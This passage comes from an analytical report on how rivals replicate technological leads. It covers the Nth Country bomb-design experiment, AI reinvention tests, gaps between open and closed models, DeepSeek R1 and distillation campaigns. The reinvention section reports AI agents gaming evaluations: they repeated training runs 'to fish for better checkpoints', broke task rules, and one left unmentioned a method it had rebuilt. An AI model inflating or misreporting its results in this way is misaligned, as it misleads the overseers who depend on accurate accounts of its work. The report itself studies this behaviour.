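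Those figures give the chance that anyone in the world makes the discovery, but a leader often worries about one particular rival. Suppose 20 equally capable groups share the 10 per cent annual chance. The chance that at least one of them finds the secret within 20 years is 88 per cent, but the chance for any particular group is 10 per cent. The 88 per cent figure applies if the groups publish, because everybody learns from the first success. Rival weapons laboratories keep their own secrets, so 10 per cent is closer to the truth for them, although a government can improve its odds by putting more people on the problem.

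The counts also mostly concern single ideas. A weapon depends on many ideas and much engineering, and a rival that lacks one essential step may be unable to build a working one. If a design needed ten separate discoveries and a rival had a 90 per cent chance of making each, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of making all ten. Otherwise, it would have to find a way around the missing ones.

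Clancy thinks discoveries are least likely to be made twice when their importance becomes obvious only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less sure. His list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and multiples are still common in it, though he hasn't counted that kind separately. If Clancy is right, a secret is safest when rivals don't know it is worth having. The Soviet Union's six-year neglect of Fuchs's report on radiation implosion suggests the same.

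## Experiments in deliberate reinvention

Historical records seldom show exactly what a rival knew. Researchers can control this in an experiment by giving people or AI models a problem that has already been solved and withholding the solution. American weapons physicists did this with the atomic bomb in the 1960s, and the physicists they chose succeeded, at least on paper. AI researchers have recently done it with methods from their own field, and most of the models fell well short of the human results.

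### The Nth Country Experiment

By the spring of 1964 four countries had tested atomic bombs, and American analysts referred to the question of who might be next as the "Nth country problem". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know whether a few capable physicists "unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a bomb from unclassified sources. It gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

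According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the physicists had to design a weapon that would give a small country real influence abroad. They could read anything in the open literature and have calculations run on the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee monitoring them only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" whether they were on the right track.

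Livermore expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965, finished their draft report in December 1966 and reached a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The total effort was about three person-years. Robert Fulton, a State Department official who heard one of the project's briefings, gave a consistent account in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (Fulton, 1967). He told his colleagues that three physicists working part-time had produced a workable design in about three years.

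Dobson and Selden did not learn whether their design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

The physicists recognised that they had two advantages over the Manhattan Project's scientists. They knew that a bomb was possible, which the earlier scientists had not, and they could read two decades of publications on related subjects. The experiment can't show how much each advantage contributed. The physicists also reported "possible security leaks" at the laboratory and in the open literature. The government still withholds the details, along with the list of what they read, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped.

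The experiment did not require anyone to build anything or produce nuclear material, which would have been the largest expense. Frank doubted that a few sheets of paper could transfer the secret of the bomb, because much of the necessary skill comes from practice. The experiment shows that a small team could reinvent a design, but turning that design into a fielded system would take much more work.

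The experiment also tested only one team, and a very good one. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Even so, a government in a hurry might need less than three years. The team chose the harder of two kinds of bomb partly because it was more interesting, and two critics of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results. The result applies only to fission bombs, because the physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

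### Inventing a training method

AI models are more convenient subjects for experiments in reinvention than physicists, who can't forget that atomic bombs work. A model's training data end at a certain date, so it has no access to later publications as long as researchers keep it off the internet. Researchers can also run the same model many times.

Many tests of AI models involve reproducing published research from a paper, often with its code and data. They measure what a developer can do once a method has been transferred to it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own) have become far better at such reproduction in the past two years. To test reinvention, researchers have to withhold the method.

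The research group Epoch AI did so in a test called InnovationEval. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, explain that the withheld method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It is a form of post-training, the stage that improves a model after its initial training. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips (GPUs). The models had no internet access. Each had to invent a new technique that would beat a strong existing method, run the experiments and write up the results. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the model's technique achieved:

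share of the gain = (model's result − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's result − baseline)

For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a technique that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 per cent of the gain.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent (Owen 2026, full report), and Owen and Bye count its technique as a failure.

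Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which improves the best score even if the technique is useless. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. A company using such agents to catch up with a rival would have to check their work carefully, or it might wrongly believe it had matched the rival.

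### When the model has already seen the answer

While Epoch was preparing its results, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the three models matched the original result.

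These runs show how much of the work remains once a rival has a published method. They can't show whether a model could have invented SDPO, because the models already had the method. Fable 5 fell short even with the paper's full description of SDPO, so learning only that such a method existed would probably not have been enough.

The training data of newer models probably includes every paper whose results earlier models were supposed to rediscover. Repeating the test with the strongest current models therefore requires a more recent discovery, preferably an unpublished one.

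### Two papers that nobody could look up

Kirgis and colleagues found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the central question of each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal parameters. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables of data is becoming less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

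They rejected both, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and never went back. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and each spent less than half of its $3,000.

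The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues note that their instructions may have encouraged this conclusion, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not just report failure.

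The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have judged the agents harshly. Some of the team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A rival that only wanted a working method could ignore their complaints about bad writing, but not the more serious ones about badly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow. A second attempt at the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

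### A task whose solution the models knew existed

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a larger experiment from August 2026 with a much better result. The experiment used a public contest in which people train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents started with a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access but knew that a better method existed.

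Fable 5 reduced the number to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600. This took almost nine days, and it had closed only about 41 per cent after the first 24 hours. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, came second with 54 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten Fable 5 in Epoch's test, closed 36 per cent. These results come from each model's best run rather than a typical one, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

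Fable 5's improvement from 2 per cent to 82 per cent should not be attributed to news of success. The speedrun contest rewards many small improvements that an agent can test quickly and combine, while Epoch wanted one new technique as good as SDPO. The models also knew much of the relevant literature. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. In another version of the speedrun, which Prime Intellect attributes to Intology, agents recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress, so results can differ greatly between versions of the same contest.

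Almost all the models found the same good ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 even found pairs of changes that helped together, although each made results worse alone. If the same is true of rival laboratories, the difficulty of making an idea work may protect it more than secrecy does.

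### What news of success could add

| Experiment | What the participants had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nth Country | News of success, hints and open literature | A design that experts judged workable |
| Epoch AI, method withheld | A baseline to beat | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Epoch AI, method known | The method | Still below the original result |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question and the web | Two rejected papers |
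| Prime Intellect | News of success and a starting method | Up to 82% of the gap |

The two experiments in which participants were told that someone had already succeeded had the best results, but they also differed from the others in the task, the participants and the other information available. None of the experiments had a comparison group that lacked only the news of success.

News of success doesn't improve any particular idea, but it can give people a reason to keep trying. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a problem has a solution, and that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. After *n* failures, the researcher should believe a solution exists with probability:

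0.5 × 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5)

| Failed attempts | Belief that a solution exists | Chance that the next attempt works | The same chance for someone with the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 35% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 10% |

A researcher who doesn't know whether a solution exists has good reason to stop early. If one does exist, six attempts give a 47 per cent chance of finding it, and 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance. These figures hold only if the researcher keeps having equally promising new ideas, and most people eventually run out.

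The detector agent might have done better if it had been told that somebody had already built the kind of detector it was working on. It could not then have concluded that no such detector was possible, and it had plenty of time and money left. But it might also have repeated its old ideas. When the AI reviewers it consulted kept criticising its drafts, it added caveats instead of starting again.

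### How to isolate the effect

A better experiment would start with unpublished problems like those Kirgis and colleagues used. The researchers would have already solved about half of these problems and tried and failed to solve the rest. They would tell every agent about this mix, so that being assigned a problem would not by itself imply that a solution existed. For each solved problem, they would randomly divide runs of the same model into two groups. They would tell only one group that somebody had solved that problem, without saying how or how well. Both groups would have the same budget and tools, and no internet access.

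The agents would have to be allowed to give up. Prime Intellect told its agents to "never stop", which suits a contest but keeps them from deciding whether to continue, the decision that news of success is most likely to affect. The researchers could let each agent move its remaining budget to another problem, and record when it did so and how many different approaches it had tried. They would also need to test the final methods themselves, because Epoch's models exaggerated their results.

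Such an experiment would need many runs. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model typically finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, or 8 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the human record. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 30 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference on a single problem. They would also need several problems, because news might help with some and not others. A third group given a hint and a fourth given the full method would show how news compares with more informative leaks.

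Even this experiment would miss one of the main effects of news in the Soviet case, which was to increase the government's effort on the hydrogen bomb, because participants in an experiment don't choose their own problem or budget. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give the news to the people who decide which projects to fund and see whether they choose differently.

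## How long leads in AI have lasted, and what ended them

Leads in AI have recently lasted months. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones, and the top American companies kept overtaking one another. The reasons these gaps close are much harder to determine, because a company that is behind can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' answers while doing its own research, and it has little reason to reveal how much each helped.

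Earlier leads were somewhat longer. Ben Cottier's 2022 study, *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, traced how other developers caught up after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a stronger model, Gopher, that December but did not announce it until December 2021, so OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was about seven months but looked like a year and a half to outsiders. Meta gave researchers a model of similar size in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Cottier concluded that the cost of computing had held rivals back most, followed by a shortage of people with the right skills.

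### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To express a gap as a length of time, the researchers look back to when the leaders were at the follower's present level:

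gap on a given day = that day − the last day when the best model anywhere was no better than the follower's best

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model called Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The first model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. If no better open model had followed, the gap would have reached six months by 18 May. The gap grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something better, so Epoch AI averages it over all the days in a period.

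The scores are uncertain, so the measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model does better in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By this lenient rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. If the open model must have the higher score, the average is six months.

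A third method converts the average difference in scores, 8 points, into time. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). The same models are four, six or seven months behind, depending on the method. A change of a month or two between reports may therefore not mean much unless both reports used the same method.

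### How large the gaps are

The gaps among the leading American companies are almost too small to measure. Each model in the table set a new high score on Epoch AI's index.

| Release date | Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
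| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

GPT-5 had held the record before November, so the lead passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice in under four months. This order is uncertain, because the 90 per cent ranges for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both run from about 155 to 165. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, scored slightly lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro had eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind.

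Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. The smallest gap was four months.

| What researchers compared | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
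| Open and closed models, overall ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall ability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The three-month figure is Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open models. It is less than half the Chinese gap for nearly the same years, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open. One reason for the difference is that Meta, an American company, released some of the best open models of that period. Another is that the comparison of countries used a stricter rule, which treated two models as level only if their scores were within a point.

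Open models seem to be further behind in finding and exploiting software flaws than they are overall. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier tests had shown a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for such work, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

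Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, puts the gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. That lag is short enough to matter for security. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### What these figures leave out

When progress is fast, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. If the improvement was steady, a seven-month gap amounted to about 36 percentage points. The gap is also the time since the leader was at the follower's level, which isn't necessarily how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

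The choice of benchmarks can change which model seems to be ahead. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, its open-weight model of July 2026. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. A reader could conclude from these results that Moonshot was ahead of Anthropic or behind it, depending on which Anthropic model they compared with Kimi K3.

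Moonshot also chose the list. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones, so its estimate probably understates their lag. Commercial use is another test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the most famous open model of 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. That is surely too sweeping about R1, but a model can match a leader's benchmark scores before it becomes as useful.

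Unreleased models make the figures even less reliable. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, which makes the public gap smaller than the real one. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. The first Chinese model to beat it on Epoch AI's index was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. Moonshot was therefore nine months behind counting from o3's release, or 13 months counting from its announcement, although OpenAI may have improved the model in between. When a follower holds back a model, as DeepMind did with Gopher, the public gap is larger than the real one.

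### From o1 to R1

OpenAI showed a preview of its model o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first prominent "reasoning model", a type of model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had released a preview of its own reasoning model by November. It published the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the model's weights and a paper on its training.

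The lead was four months if it runs from preview to finished model, and about two months from preview to preview. R1 was close to o1 but not clearly its equal. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* counts five wins for R1 on the 11 benchmarks where DeepSeek compared the two. Epoch AI's scores are 142.7 for the full version of o1 and 139.3 for R1, a difference worth about three months at the usual rate of progress. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unfamiliar machine-learning tasks, no open model had matched o1 even 11 months after its preview, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

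On 28 January Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. But in the same week, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Fortune (2025) noted that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details.

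Both of OpenAI's statements could be true. A company can work out for itself how to train a reasoning model and still use a rival's answers as some of its training examples. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his remark is good evidence that DeepSeek worked out the ideas itself. But he was judging from DeepSeek's paper, and he could not tell from it what was in the training data.

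### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model tried each problem 16 times. A simple program rewarded correct answers that were in the required format, and the training then made the more successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek measured success relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

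advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 each, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns more from a rare success than from a common one, and nobody has to show it how to solve the problem.

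DeepSeek first used this method alone to make a model called R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model began to check its own work and try different approaches, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek started by training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected examples.

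DeepSeek developed its own technique for comparing attempts, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and published it in February 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1 appeared. GRPO simplified a method that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. DeepSeek was therefore already working on the problem when OpenAI showed that a solution existed, and its work built partly on OpenAI's older publications. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly wrote that DeepSeek had added its own ideas to what others had published, as Entrepreneur reported.

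DeepSeek gave more of the history in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. Its first attempts, with small models, failed because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked only when the researchers moved to much larger models. They also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible answers the way DeepMind's AlphaGo searches through moves in Go, but gave up on both as the main method.

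These dead ends are evidence of real research, since a team that had OpenAI's recipe would not have needed to explore them. They also show how little OpenAI's public hints revealed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, members of the team discussed chains of thought, backtracking and the benefits of letting a model think for longer. Sequoia described o1 as combining language models with "AlphaGo-style" reinforcement learning. A rival that took this literally might have started with AlphaGo's search method, which DeepSeek could not make work.

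### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

DeepSeek trained its base model on web pages and e-books, and it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add this material on purpose. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers also denied, in exchanges with *Nature*'s referees, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check these claims.

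The company reported applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1's outputs could have been on the web. The trained model solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's finished version. The method can therefore improve reasoning without any help from o1. But R1 scored much higher, at 79.8 per cent, so the test does not prove that R1 gained nothing from other companies' outputs.

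*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* does not make clear whether DeepSeek ran this test before o1 appeared or ran it later on a model older than o1. If the test came first, DeepSeek had seen reinforcement learning work before it heard of OpenAI's success. DeepSeek said it wanted a model that had not been trained on any reasoning examples, which suggests that it chose the model for its age.

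If DeepSeek had deliberately modelled its reasoning on OpenAI's, the easiest way would have been through the examples it added after R1-Zero. Those later training stages raised the AIME score by only two points, from 77.9 to 79.8 per cent, but doubled the share of hard programming problems solved, from 17 to 34 per cent. So the core mathematical ability came from reinforcement learning on the base model, while outside help could have contributed more to programming.

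Outside researchers mostly believe DeepSeek's denial that it used OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, could not rule out that the company had used them. But other laboratories had tried the method, and he thought their results showed that it was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

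| What R1 may have drawn on | Evidence | Likely importance |
|---|---|---|
| News of success | o1 was public four months before R1 | Probably gave DeepSeek a reason to spend more on work it had already begun |
| Published work | R1's methods build on earlier papers, some of them from OpenAI | Large |
| Model outputs | DeepSeek admits to OpenAI answers in its web data; nobody has published proof of deliberate use | Some, but impossible to measure |
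| Its own research | GRPO, the failed experiments and Chen's remark | Large |

R1 is best described as a reinvention by people who had a hint and knew that someone else had succeeded, like the two-stage hydrogen bombs that followed the American one. As in the dispute over the Third Idea, it is still uncertain what the inventors had already seen. But by releasing R1, DeepSeek also ended the secret for everyone else. By September 2025 the model had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, and Sun thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on it in some way.

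### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The accusations have since become more specific. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

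| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning, tools, coding and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning and grading of answers |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In others, it had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic traced the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

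DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was small, but a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 47 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A model of the same size that learned from 800,000 of R1's outputs solved 72.6 per cent. The exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek amount to about a fifth of those 800,000, and R1's training began with only a few thousand examples. The count therefore doesn't establish whether Claude's answers helped DeepSeek much.

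These disclosures make the original accusation more believable, because they describe DeepSeek doing later, or to another company, what OpenAI accused it of doing to o1, but they are not evidence about R1. Anthropic's disclosure was about Claude and gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it cited the campaigns as proof that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it did not measure how large that part is.

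In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic. He pointed out that companies everywhere use distillation. Anthropic acknowledges this, but most of those companies distil their own models. By the end of September, OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

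On 8 September the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. Anthropic has separately named seven laboratories. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), none of these disclosures shows how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

Distillation is hard to classify. The answers o1 gives are at most a hint of how OpenAI trained it. But training another model on enough of these answers can transfer part of the ability itself, whereas a European potter could not have learned to make porcelain from finished cups, however many he had. A company that relies on distillation can follow the leader very closely, as MiniMax did, but it has to wait for the leader to release something.

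### Two discoveries by AI in 2026

AI systems now make discoveries themselves, and two cases from late 2026 raise the question of whether such discoveries are independent. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a "Joint statement" on cryptography that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

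If the companies did work separately, this is a multiple discovery like that of public-key cryptography, but with a much shorter gap between the discoverers. Outsiders can't tell how short, because the statement gave no dates for the discoveries. It also didn't specify whether the two companies had found the same weakness or different ones. They had models of similar ability, the same published mathematics and the same reasons to test encryption, so it is not very surprising that the discoveries came close together. Their announcement also lets every other laboratory know that such a search can succeed.

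The second case is a dispute over an enzyme system. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

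Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger role in guiding the search than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If that is right, ideas from Copenhagen could not have reached Claude or the biology team through those conversations, the most direct route. Independent discovery is also plausible because anyone can search the public DNA databases, and two teams looking for the same kind of pattern could easily find the same system.

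As with von Ohain and Whittle's patent, similar results can't establish what the discoverer knew. But an AI company should be able to produce much better evidence than a historian of the 1930s can. It has the instructions people gave the agents, a record of what the agents did, and the cutoff date of the model's training data. Outside investigators could compare these with the dates of the Copenhagen team's conversations. Without that comparison, the case rests on Anthropic's description of its own rules.

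### Which routes can be measured

A follower in AI can learn from the leader in at least five ways, and it can also work things out independently.

| Route | What researchers can count | What they usually can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Papers, their dates and who cites them | Whether the follower needed them |
| Open weights | Releases, downloads and models built on them | Private use |
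| Staff moves | People who change employer | What they tell their new colleagues |
| Distillation | Accounts and exchanges that the leader detects | Undetected use, and the effect on the follower's model |
| Theft | Cases that the victim discovers and discloses | All the others |
| Reinvention | Results of experiments that withhold a method | What a real company knew when it did the work |

Open weights are the easiest to measure because the release is public and many developers name the model they started from. Staff moves are also fairly visible. *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes the 21 researchers behind o1 as the most sought-after people in the field less than a year after its release. Listing where each of them went would be simple, but the list wouldn't show which ideas they took with them. A researcher who copies no files may still remember which approaches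 failed, and that can save a new employer months of work.

Only the leading company can measure distillation of its models, and only in part. *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* (Palazzolo) reports that OpenAI's researchers believed some rivals were training their reasoning models on o1's outputs. A company can look for this in its own traffic, but not when a rival buys records of other people's conversations with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes that practice as hard to trace.

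Reinvention is hardest to measure because researchers usually infer it when a follower catches up and nobody finds theft, distillation or a useful publication. Investigators miss many cases of these other routes, so this method will tend to overstate reinvention. Some of DeepSeek's critics have made the opposite mistake of treating any proven contact as the whole explanation.

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zhang Yiming, who founded TikTok's parent company ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If they obeyed, comparing ByteDance's lag with that of a similar Chinese company that did distil would suggest how many months distillation saves. The estimate would be very rough, because the two companies would also differ in their chips, staff and data, and ByteDance may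 have picked up other models' answers from the web, as DeepSeek did.

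## What would slow or speed replication of AI without theft

A rival that obtains neither the leader's model nor its designs can still reach the leader's present level, because training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year. By recent estimates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute would take between nine months and four years, by which time the leader will have a better model. How long it takes depends largely on how many new methods the rival can find or learn about.

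### How long a rival with less compute needs

Suppose a rival has k times less training compute than the leader used, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g every year. After t years, matching the leader's original result takes gᵗ times less compute, so the rival can do it once gᵗ = k. In natural logarithms:

t = ln k ÷ ln g

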